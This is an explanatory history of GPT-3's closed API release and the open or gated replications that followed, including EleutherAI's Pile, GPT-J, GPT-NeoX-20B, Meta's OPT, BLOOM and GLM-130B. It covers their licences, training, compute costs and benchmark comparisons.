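# Open replications and gated research releases of large language models, 2020–2022

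## GPT-3's closed release and the models that followed

The AI company OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model, in a research paper in May 2020. It published the design and test results but kept the trained model on its own servers, and from June 2020 outsiders could use it only through an online interface that OpenAI controlled. Over the next two years, five other groups trained similar models and released the models themselves: EleutherAI, a volunteer collective; Meta; BigScience, an international research workshop; the Russian search company Yandex; and Tsinghua University in Beijing together with the company Zhipu AI. Some let anyone download their models, while Meta required an application for its largest. The groups also disagreed about what people should be allowed to do with the models.

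### What the weights are, and what a holder can do with them

A language model is a program that estimates which token, usually a word or part of a word, comes next. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, give the usual definition, in which the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it.

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … 

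A language model writes text by picking a likely next token, adding it to the end and repeating the step. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts gradually until the model's predictions fit a very large body of text. The number of parameters is the common measure of a model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports that such models grew from 100 million parameters to 17 billion over the preceding few years, while GPT-3 has 175 billion.

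The weights of Tsinghua's GLM-130B take up about 260 gigabytes, or two bytes for each of its 130 billion parameters, according to its code repository, zai-org's *GLM-130B*. At the same precision, GPT-3's weights would take up roughly 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

Anyone who has a model's weights file can trace the model's internal computations to find out how it arrives at an output (interpretability research), fine-tune it by training it further on examples they choose, and share copies of it. They can also run it on their own machines, where the developer has no way of knowing what they do with it or even that they are running it.

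Someone who uses the model through an API (application programming interface) sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. The developer can log the requests, filter the answers, swap the model behind the interface or close the user's account. If the API offers fine-tuning, it also runs on the developer's machines, under rules the developer sets.

API-only access to GPT-3 made it harder for researchers to compare other models with it. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) had to rely on an outside estimate of the sizes of the GPT-3 models on the API, because OpenAI had not confirmed them. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) found that Meta's model was much better than GPT-3 at recognising racist and sexist statements. They could only speculate that Meta's training data, which included unmoderated social media discussions, had helped, or that the API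 had safety mechanisms that the GPT-3 described in its original paper lacked. With GPT-3's weights, they could have ruled out the second explanation.

Developers also lose control over how a model is used when they release its weights. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its later models, and argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the weights on their own hardware. It added that anyone who has the weights can often remove the safeguards. OpenAI was defending its own business model, but these technical points are not in dispute.

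Anyone who obtains a model's weights still needs hardware that can run it. Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, OPT-175B, needed 16 specialised processors (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, 2022). The Tsinghua team chose 130 billion parameters because a model of that size runs on a single server with eight such processors. They then stored each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, which let the model run on four high-end consumer graphics cards with almost no loss in test scores (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *GLM-130B*, 2022). That put it within the budget of an ordinary university laboratory, though not of many private individuals.

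### GPT-3: a published paper and a controlled interface

Before GPT-3, teams usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues showed that a large enough model can often do a task without this training. They left the weights unchanged and put the task in the prompt, either as an instruction alone (zero-shot) or with worked examples, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right zero-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score was state of the art, even compared with fine-tuned models that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 did less well on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

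Because GPT-3 could perform many tasks from typed instructions, a company could rent out access to it without giving customers the weights. Its ability to write realistic news articles was also worrying, since human evaluators found them hard to tell from real ones.

OpenAI had faced that worry once before, in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in four successively larger versions over nine months (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). It published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse.

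On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that it would offer GPT-3 through an API instead of publishing its weights. The API launched as a private beta that people had to ask to join, free for the first two months according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). The announcement gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling access would help pay for OpenAI's research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have used them directly, whereas an API would make them available to small businesses. Finally, OpenAI wrote that because nobody could foresee every use, it "feels inherently safer" to start with an API and widen access over time than to publish a model "where access cannot be adjusted" once harmful applications emerge.

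The argument from cost weakened fastest, since the Tsinghua team could run its model on four graphics cards in 2022. Revenue gives OpenAI a reason to keep the weights, but it hardly gives one to a volunteer group or a publicly funded workshop. The remaining argument is misuse, which every later developer had to discuss. Its force depends partly on whether people can get similar weights elsewhere, and in 2020 they could not.

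OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who would use it and how the applicant planned to deal with misuse. It considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts especially prone to abuse, and it preferred designs with a human in the loop, content filters or limits on length. It cut off uses such as harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (campaigning that poses as a grassroots movement). By September 2020, a separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants for "a very limited number" of places, and OpenAI was giving priority to research on fairness and representation.

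That same month OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. By March 2021, more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers were using the model, according to OpenAI figures cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

On November 18, 2021, after seventeen months, OpenAI (2021) dropped the GPT-3 waiting list for developers in supported countries, but it still did not publish the model's weights. It said that progress on safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better, had made the wider access possible. Cuba, Iran and Russia were among the countries still excluded, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). The content rules still banned political campaign material and all adult content, among other things. OpenAI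 admitted that its systems could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable uses of adult content.

### Forms of access by 2022

By 2022 a developer with a finished model could choose among roughly five arrangements.

- It could publish a paper and let nobody outside use the model. DeepMind, Google's sister company, did this with its model Gopher.
- It could offer an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.
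- It could give the weights to applicants it approved, usually for noncommercial research. This is gated research access, and Meta chose it for OPT-175B.
- It could let anyone download the weights under a use-restricted licence. The main example is the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) that BigScience adopted for its model BLOOM: people may copy and modify the model but may not put it to a list of forbidden uses.
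- It could let anyone download them under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows nearly any use, including commercial use. EleutherAI released its models this way.

Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, arranges releases on a similar scale with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The scale measures how much of a system the developer releases, regardless of what the licence permits. BLOOM and EleutherAI's GPT-J therefore both count as "fully open", although only BLOOM's users accept a list of forbidden uses. In what follows, "open weights" means weights that anyone may download, whatever the licence then allows.

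Gating gives developers limited control over downloadable models, because they cannot fully monitor where the files go after release. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical barrier for such models, though she grants that it still makes sharing harder. An API keeps the files with the developer but prevents most research on the model's internals.

Solaiman also plotted language models by size and form of release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to be open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. In early 2022, Black and colleagues knew of only five freely available models or families of models that were larger than GPT-2 and worked in the same way as GPT-3. The largest had 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth of GPT-3's size, and one of the five did not run with the code that came with it.

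### The releases and the groups behind them

None of the groups had GPT-3's weights, so they replicated it only loosely, by training new models meant to approach its published size and performance or at least to belong to the same class. All of them could use the GPT-3 paper as a guide, and several used one another's data and code.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Released by | Licence | Who could get the weights |
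|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | EleutherAI | Permissive | Anyone |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | EleutherAI | Permissive | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | EleutherAI | Permissive | Anyone |
| OPT | From May 2022 | 125 million to 175 billion | Meta AI | Noncommercial | Anyone, up to 66 billion; approved applicants for 175 billion |
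| YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 100 billion | Yandex | Permissive | Anyone |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | BigScience | Use-restricted (RAIL) | Anyone |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Noncommercial research only | Publicly accessible, for research use |

Meta AI built OPT to match the GPT-3 family in size and performance. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access to the largest version. The smaller ones were openly available from the start, except for the 66-billion-parameter model, which followed a little later. All came with a noncommercial licence, which Meta said was meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

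BigScience grew out of a grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Hugging Face and French NLP researchers founded it, and more than 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered, including linguists, lawyers, philosophers and engineers. They trained BLOOM on 46 natural languages, whereas GPT-3 and OPT were trained mainly on English.

Yandex released YaLM-100B for academic and commercial use seven months after OpenAI opened its API to all developers in supported countries, a list that excluded Russia. A team from Tsinghua and Zhipu AI trained GLM-130B on equal amounts of English and Chinese text between May 6 and July 3, 2022. The team released its code under Apache 2.0, but the license for the weights, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License*, limits users to noncommercial research and prohibits military use.

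EleutherAI had the earliest releases and the least money. According to its own history, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded it in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper, as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in public. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Members were unpaid, anyone could join and read along, and the group depended on donors such as the cloud company CoreWeave for computing power.

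## How EleutherAI rebuilt a GPT-3-like model

EleutherAI's volunteers could learn the model's size, general layout and many of its training settings from the GPT-3 paper. They still needed a large body of text, software to spread training over many chips, the chips themselves and a way to test the result. EleutherAI had no formal membership, and its volunteers could leave at any time. Phang and colleagues recall that some lost interest or delivered work late. Volunteers started projects themselves and recruited others on the Discord server. Once a project had taken shape, they could ask for a share of the group's donated computing time.

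### The Pile

OpenAI had published few details of GPT-3's training text and no copy of it, so EleutherAI collected its own. Other large models got most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages going back to 2008, but EleutherAI's members were dissatisfied with its average quality. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) cited earlier findings that varied training text helps a model handle unfamiliar subjects, and that a model can learn a new field from a fairly small amount of text. The members therefore mixed a filtered version of Common Crawl with many smaller collections. The resulting dataset, described in a preprint on January 1, 2021, contained 825 GiB of mostly English text from 22 sources (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte).

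Black and colleagues sort the sources into five kinds. The last column below adds up the weights that Gao and colleagues gave to each source.

| Kind of text | Sources | Share of the training mix |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | Biomedical papers and abstracts, arXiv preprints, US court opinions, patent backgrounds, philosophy papers, grant abstracts | 37% |
| Web pages | Filtered Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, Stack Exchange, English Wikipedia | 35% |
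| Prose | Three collections of books | 15% |
| Dialogue | Film and YouTube subtitles, chat logs, Hacker News comments, European Parliament proceedings | 4% |
| Miscellaneous | GitHub code, mathematics problems, the emails of the energy company Enron | 9% |

The Pile's designers followed OpenAI in repeating the text they thought best, so some sources have more weight in training than their size suggests. One full pass over the Pile includes Wikipedia three times, the biomedical papers twice and Common Crawl once. The repeats increase a full pass from 825 GiB to 1,254 GiB.

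Gao and colleagues also used the Pile to find out where GPT-3 was weak. They could not simply compare its prediction error, or loss, on the different sources, since some kinds of text are harder to predict for any model. As a yardstick they trained a much smaller model, the size of GPT-2, on the Pile itself. For each source they then calculated

Δ = (GPT-3's loss on the source − GPT-3's loss on web pages) − (small model's loss on the source − small model's loss on web pages)

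where the web pages are the ones linked from Reddit. A high Δ means that GPT-3 did worse on a source than its general ability would predict. Academic writing was one of its weak spots. Small models trained on the Pile also predicted all of its sources better than models trained only on Common Crawl. That is hardly surprising, as they had seen text of the same kinds, and their gains on outside tests are better evidence for the mixture.

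The form of the text mattered as well as its subject. The Pile's copy of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, keeps questions and answers together. According to the first version of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, by Black and colleagues, a model trained on it may answer a request for a Java program with both the program and a discussion of the code, much as a user of one of those sites would.

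Besides its deliberate repeats, the Pile contains accidental duplicates. Gao and colleagues removed what they could, but warned that some documents might still appear in both the training text and the samples held back for testing. By the time EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B, several studies had found that models learn better from text without duplicates, and most other developers were removing them. EleutherAI lacked the computing time to test this on a large model and used the Pile as it was.

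The model's loss on held-back text kept falling after the first full pass through the training data, so Black and colleagues saw no sign of harm. This is weak evidence if some of the held-back documents were also in the training text, because a model can do well on those from memory. Black and colleagues also found it hard to dismiss the researchers who had reached the opposite result. They recommended removing duplicates from the training data of any commercial model to make it less likely to leak that data.

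### GPT-Neo and GPT-J on Google's chips

Connor Leahy already had access to tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips, through a Google programme that gives researchers free computing time. To use them for a large model, the group had to work with Google's TensorFlow library and Mesh TensorFlow, a more obscure library built on top of it that splits a model across many chips. EleutherAI's history contains many complaints about both.

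The volunteers used this code to train the two GPT-Neo models. According to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), every other layer of GPT-Neo attends only to the previous 256 tokens, a common way to save computation. The group thought of these models as practice for something far larger and left the finished weights in storage for months. When it released them in March 2021, the group was surprised by how much attention the models got.

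For GPT-J, Ben Wang wrote new software in JAX, another Google library. Aran Komatsuzaki, who had proposed the project and planned the model, compared Wang's code with the GPT-Neo code in his release post. On the same set of TPUs, Wang's code processed 151,000 tokens a second while training a model of 6 billion parameters, and the GPT-Neo code processed 148,000 while training a model less than half that size. Komatsuzaki dropped the short-range attention because it would hardly have sped up a model of GPT-J's size.

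GPT-J trained for about five weeks (InfoQ, 2021) on 400 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues measured about 0.29 tokens per byte of the Pile, so one pass through it, including repeated data, is just under 400 billion tokens. Training therefore covered the whole mixture about once.

In his newsletter, Import AI (2021), OpenAI's former policy director Jack Clark called it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing power for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it. He asked whether the company wanted such models to spread on the open internet. He pointed out that EleutherAI had at least published its reasons.

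### CoreWeave's GPUs

The group had meanwhile found hardware for a bigger model. On January 2, 2021, the day after the Pile preprint appeared, it announced that CoreWeave would provide enough graphics processors (GPUs) to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, try to distil the model into a smaller one that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side paid the other. Stella Biderman, who announced the deal, said that CoreWeave was keen on open-source code and on "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Microsoft had licensed GPT-3 a few months before.

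EleutherAI wrote a third set of training software, GPT-NeoX, on top of two open-source libraries, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed. It eventually trained the 20-billion-parameter model on 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of twelve servers.

The model was too large to train on one GPU. At two bytes each, its 20 billion weights take up 40 gigabytes, the entire memory of one of the A100s that CoreWeave supplied, and training requires storing several more numbers for every weight. The team split the matrices in each layer between two GPUs and divided the 44 layers into four consecutive groups, each on its own pair of GPUs. One copy of the model therefore occupied all eight GPUs in a server, which kept the heaviest traffic between chips inside that server. Each of the twelve servers worked on different text, and after every step they combined their corrections to the weights.

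### Settings and design of GPT-NeoX-20B

Developers usually try out several values for a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, and keep whichever works best. EleutherAI could not afford to do this with a 20-billion-parameter model, so it started from the values OpenAI had published. OpenAI had not trained a model of exactly this size. The team therefore chose a learning rate between those of the 13-billion and 175-billion versions of GPT-3, 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. (One passage of the paper prints a number ten times smaller, but the tables of settings have this one.)

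Black and colleagues took the number of tokens per step, about 3.15 million, from the largest GPT-3 because it made good use of the hardware, but they suspected it was too many for a smaller model. They were also unsure about weight decay, which keeps the weights from growing too large, and set it to 0.01 where GPT-3 had 0.1. In the first version of their paper, they called much of the knowledge of how to choose such settings "effectively a folk art", available only to staff at a few private companies. They thought their settings were almost certainly not the best, since their data and design differed from OpenAI's.

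Like GPT-3, GPT-NeoX-20B is a transformer. It turns each token into a list of 6,144 numbers and passes these lists through its layers. Each layer has an attention part, which adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a feed-forward part, which processes each list separately. Most of the design follows GPT-3, and most of the differences come from GPT-J.

One departure is the way the model keeps track of word order. Attention compares tokens without regard to where they stand, so a transformer needs some marker of position. GPT-3 learned a separate list of numbers for each position and added it to the token's own. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary position embeddings instead. Before attention compares two tokens, the model rotates pairs of numbers in their lists by an angle proportional to each token's position. The comparison of a token at position m with one at position n then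 becomes

score = (query of m)ᵀ × R(n − m) × (key of n)

where the query and the key are the two lists that attention compares and R(n − m) is the leftover rotation. Only the distance between the tokens affects R, so the model treats two words that are three tokens apart in the same way wherever they occur. Following GPT-J, the team rotated only a quarter of the numbers, which gave the best balance of quality and speed in its early experiments.

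GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B also differ from GPT-3 in the order of work within a layer. GPT-3 runs attention first and passes the result to the feed-forward part, while the two EleutherAI models run both parts at once on the same input and add the results. GPUs that share a layer have to exchange partial sums whenever the model adds a result, so the parallel arrangement needs one exchange where the serial one needs two. In GPT-J's code this made training 15% faster, and early in training the model learned about as well as with the serial order.

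Here the team made a mistake. Each part of a layer first applies a layer norm, a step that rescales the numbers with the help of a few learned weights. GPT-J has one norm that both parts share:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

The GPT-NeoX code gave the feed-forward part a norm of its own:

x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

Training had gone too far to restart by the time anyone noticed the error. Later experiments on small models found no difference in performance, and Black and colleagues disclosed the error in the revised version of their paper. It is probably harmless, though nobody repeated the full training run to check.

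The team also trained a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, on the Pile. The GPT-2 tokenizer was trained on web pages, and its longest tokens included scraps of website code such as "BuyableInstoreAndOnline". The new tokenizer's longest tokens are mostly scientific terms such as "immunohistochemistry". It also has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in program code. A short Python function that took 55 tokens with the GPT-2 tokenizer takes 39 with the new one, and the Pile as a whole takes about 10% fewer. The two tokenizers use about the same number of tokens on ordinary web text, but the new one needs more for a few common names, such as "Schwarzenegger", which went from one token to five.

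### How much computing the training took

A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For every token, each weight is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works backwards through the layers to calculate how to adjust that weight.

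GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens, or 4.73 × 10¹¹ tokens in all. With the new tokenizer, that is roughly a third more than one pass over the Pile. The estimate is then

6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4.73 × 10¹¹) ≈ 5.7 × 10²² operations.

The hardware figures offer a check. Black and colleagues report that each GPU sustained 117 teraFLOPS (117 trillion operations a second) and that training took 1,830 hours, about eleven weeks:

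96 × (1.17 × 10¹⁴) × 1,830 × 3,600 ≈ 7.4 × 10²² operations.

This figure is about 30% higher, probably because the program recomputed some results to save memory. The published settings show that it discarded most intermediate results of the forward pass and calculated them again during the backward pass. That adds about two operations per weight and token, which raises the factor in the formula to 8 and the formula's estimate to 7.6 × 10²². If the 117 teraFLOPS include the repeated work, the two figures agree to within a few per cent. GPT-J had a similar gap. Komatsuzaki put its speed at 5.4 petaFLOPS by the simple formula and at 8.1 when he included recomputation and the attention calculations that the formula ignores.

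OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which by the simple formula took roughly 3.1 × 10²³ operations, between five and six times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B. EleutherAI trained its model on more text than OpenAI did, so GPT-3 required more computation only because it had more parameters.

### Why the group stopped at 20 billion

EleutherAI had set out to match GPT-3's size but lacked the GPUs. According to its history, the GPT-NeoX code could handle models of 175 billion parameters and more by the spring of 2021. A worldwide GPU shortage had set in just as the code was ready, and in July 2021 the group was still trying to obtain GPUs with CoreWeave.

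EleutherAI ended up with 96 GPUs, too few to train a model the size of GPT-3. At the speed they reached on GPT-NeoX-20B, a run the size of GPT-3's would have taken about fourteen months without interruption. Preparation would have added to that, since scaling tests and evaluation for the 20-billion-parameter model had already used the equivalent of another 920 hours. It would have been hard to find donors willing to lend a cluster for that long and volunteers willing to maintain it.

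The group may also have felt less need to build a larger model. In its history, it wrote that an open GPT-3 "was never our final ambition" and described large models as a step towards research on AI safety. The smaller model was also easier for others to use. Black and colleagues calculated that it ran most economically on a single professional graphics card or a pair of high-end consumer ones. Still, nothing in EleutherAI's account suggests that the group would have turned down the hardware for a bigger model.

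### The evaluation harness

To evaluate its models, EleutherAI wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that runs the same tests on many models. Each test has a single implementation, with fixed wording and a version number. The program works with both downloaded weights and models behind an API. On many tests, it compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The team had to leave out T0, another language model, because its API did not provide those probabilities.

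Test scores depend heavily on details such as prompt wording. Black and colleagues found that their results for GPT-3 did not always match OpenAI's, which they attributed to slightly different prompts. On TriviaQA without worked examples, EleutherAI's evaluation harness gave 40.9% for the largest GPT-3 model on the API, compared with 64.3% in OpenAI's paper. Prompt wording may not explain the whole gap if the API model differed from the one in the paper. GPT-NeoX-20B scored 25.9% on the same test, so comparing it with OpenAI's published figure would have made it seem much further behind than it was. A note to the results table on GPT-J's Hugging Face page also cautions that scores from different developers may not be directly comparable.

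Black and colleagues ran several families of models through one program and also found that five worked examples in the prompt considerably improved the results of their own model and Meta's FairSeq models on a widely used test of academic knowledge. The paper that introduced the test had wrongly concluded from GPT-3 alone that such examples did not help.

Even with the harness, cost limited EleutherAI's testing. It tested GPT-3 only without worked examples because it had to pay for each query. It had designed much of GPT-NeoX-20B with programming in mind, but it never measured how well the model wrote code because it had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the existing tests.

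The harness also could not detect whether a model had been trained on the test questions. Wang and Komatsuzaki (2021), in *GPT-J-6B*, acknowledge that nobody had checked the Pile for copies of the test sets, and add that OpenAI had failed to remove some copies from GPT-3's training text. Other groups still adopted the harness, and by late 2022 Phang and colleagues counted it and the Pile among the common tools of language-model research.

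## How long replication took and how close the copies came

Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper on May 28, 2020. Within seven months, a rival company had trained a better model, which it kept private. Researchers outside such companies waited nearly two years for the weights of a model of GPT-3's size.

### Private equivalents and public weights

| Model | Parameters | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could get the weights |
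|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | December 2020 (finished) | 7 | Nobody outside |
| HyperCLOVA (Naver) | 204 billion | May 2021 (announced) | 12 | Nobody outside |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 6 billion | June 2021 | 12 | Anyone |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | August 2021 | 14 | Nobody outside (API only) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI) | 20 billion | February 2022 | 20 | Anyone |
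| OPT-175B (Meta) | 175 billion | May 2022 | 23 | Approved applicants |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 176 billion | July 2022 | 25 | Anyone |

Ben Cottier researched the private models for Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how GPT-3's capabilities spread to other developers. He wanted to know how policy could slow such spread. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models.

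He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicted the next token, used all its weights for every token and had taken at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. GPT-NeoX-20B falls just short of that training threshold. He defined a replication more strictly, as a newly trained model of the same design that scored within 2% of the original on the same tests. OPT-175B was the first to meet this definition, though only narrowly. EleutherAI was the only other group he knew of that had tried.

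DeepMind, the South Korean internet company Naver and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs do not seem to have tried to make an exact copy. DeepMind had already begun training larger language models when GPT-3 appeared, which helps explain the company's speed.

In a post defending its plan to release a large model, EleutherAI cited OpenAI's estimate that it led replications by about six months at best. Judging by Gopher, this was about right for a rival with DeepMind's chips and staff, and far too short for everybody else. Outsiders could hardly have checked the estimate at the time, because DeepMind did not publish its paper on Gopher until December 2021. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months, which would make its head start longer than a count from the publication date.

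EleutherAI supported its case with six models from organisations that it believed were acquiring the same capability. Two of them, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were older than GPT-3 and no more than a tenth of its size. Cottier estimated that a third, the Chinese model PanGu-α, used about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation, and he was 90% confident that it was clearly weaker than GPT-3. The list is good evidence that many organisations wanted such a model, but weaker evidence that they already had one.

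The time it took to match GPT-3 also understates how far the open models trailed, because the closed ones kept improving. Google had published PaLM, a model clearly better than GPT-3, a month before Meta released OPT. On November 15, 2022, when Gopher was almost two years old, Cottier was still 90% confident that no model with freely downloadable weights was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. He thought GLM-130B probably was better, but found that people had to apply for its weights.

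### Money, engineers and published detail

Cottier concluded that the cost of computing slowed the replications most, followed by the difficulty of finding people who could train models of this size. His estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B follow, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
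| All computing, including tests and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better hardware accounted for much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final training run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 chips, while Meta used the newer A100, which is up to six times as efficient. The same training run was therefore far cheaper for anyone who waited two years, regardless of what OpenAI had published.

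Salaries and data cost much less than computing. In Cottier's model of an average project, computing costs about sixteen times as much as wages, and he thinks OpenAI could have collected GPT-3's raw training text for around $660,000. Money and skill can partly replace each other. He estimates that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a computing budget of about $2 million, while $10 million would cover enough mistakes for four people with two years of relevant experience between them to succeed.

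Cottier was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, no university, very small company, independent group or state laboratory had built a publicly known GPT-3-like model on its own. Companies with more than $10 million in capital built these models, sometimes with academic or state partners. BLOOM fits this pattern, since Hugging Face was among its founders.

EleutherAI took its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier's best guess is that this shortened the GPT-NeoX-20B project by only a month. He thinks the project took two months longer because there was no open training code, and another four weeks because there was no ready dataset or code to prepare one. Meta, which had more engineers, lost perhaps two weeks to the lack of open code. By these estimates, EleutherAI lost only about three of its twenty months to missing code and data, which is consistent with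 the group's complaint that it could not get enough GPUs.

According to Cottier, Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, and lacked only the conviction that models like GPT-3 were useful and would improve predictably with size. He ranks publicity about GPT-3 first among the things that sped up replication, ahead of donated computing and open-source training tools. He guesses that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier work on scaling, another developer would have needed about six months to discover the same thing, with a range of one to eighteen months.

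Cottier warns that his figures are often uncertain by a factor of ten and that nine models from one field are a small sample. The ranking that puts money first is more reliable than any single number because the gaps between the costs are large. His estimates of delays in weeks and months are closer to informed guesses.

### Scores against GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT on 16 standard language tasks, using GPT-3's prompts and comparing their results with OpenAI's published scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 tasks and fell short on 3, including ARC Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and MultiRC, a reading test. On the other 3, both families' scores changed erratically as the models got larger, probably because the tests were so small (one has only 56 questions).

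The averages cover 14 of the 16 tasks. Zhang and colleagues dropped MultiRC, which seemed to favour GPT-3, and WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences and seemed to favour OPT. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published MultiRC score even when they ran OpenAI's model through the API, so at least part of that gap came from differences in how the two teams ran the test. The comparison is less clear when the prompt includes worked examples. Zhang and colleagues describe those averages as similar, but write in the caption to their graph that OPT lags behind GPT-3.

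OPT did worse than GPT-3 on most measures of offensive output. It scored 69.5 to GPT-3's 67.2 on CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart (lower is better). It was also more likely to continue a text with toxic language. The two models scored nearly the same on StereoSet, another test of stereotyping.

Cottier counted OPT as a replication because its accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's on the 14 tests he could compare, which just met his limit. He admitted that the limit was somewhat arbitrary and that he had chosen it partly because Meta called its model comparable to GPT-3, which makes the verdict a little circular. Readers then told him that people who had used both models found OPT much worse in practice. He replied that he would probably not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again.

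People may have disagreed partly because they had different versions of GPT-3 in mind. By 2022 OpenAI's API offered versions trained to follow instructions, and OPT had no such training. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT tended to answer a direct instruction by writing a conversation that began with the instruction, and that it easily got stuck repeating itself. An ordinary user would quickly notice both faults, but they would not show up in results on the 16 tasks.

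To evaluate GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues ran their own models and OpenAI's through the same evaluation harness. Each score in the table is the percentage of questions a model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | GPT-J (6 billion) | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7 billion) | GPT-NeoX-20B | Largest GPT-3 (about 175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 68.3 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
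| HellaSwag (choose the most plausible continuation) | 51.8 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 59.2 |
| ARC Challenge (hard school science) | 34.0 | 33.4 | 38.0 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 17.0 | 19.6 | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| Subtraction of two-digit numbers | 21.6 | 7.6 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

GPT-J and Curie, which are nearly equal in size, score similarly on the four language tests, as expected. The scores of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B are 30% to 46% of the way from Curie's to those of the largest GPT-3, depending on the test. On a logarithmic scale, which suits the way these models improve with size, 20 billion parameters is about a third of the way from Curie's 6.7 billion to the largest GPT-3's 175 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B was therefore about as good as a GPT-3 of 20 billion parameters would have been, and it fell short of the largest GPT-3 mainly because it was smaller.

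Arithmetic is the exception. Black and colleagues suspect that the many equations in the Pile helped their models, and cite evidence that GPT-J did better on a calculation the more often it occurred in the training text, so memorization may account for much of the high subtraction score. They could not explain why GPT-NeoX-20B scored well below FairSeq 13B, a smaller Meta model, on HellaSwag. Both EleutherAI models gained about five to six percentage points on average when the prompt contained five worked examples, far more than the FairSeq models did. The table leaves out worked examples, so it may understate how useful GPT-NeoX-20B was to someone who wrote careful prompts.

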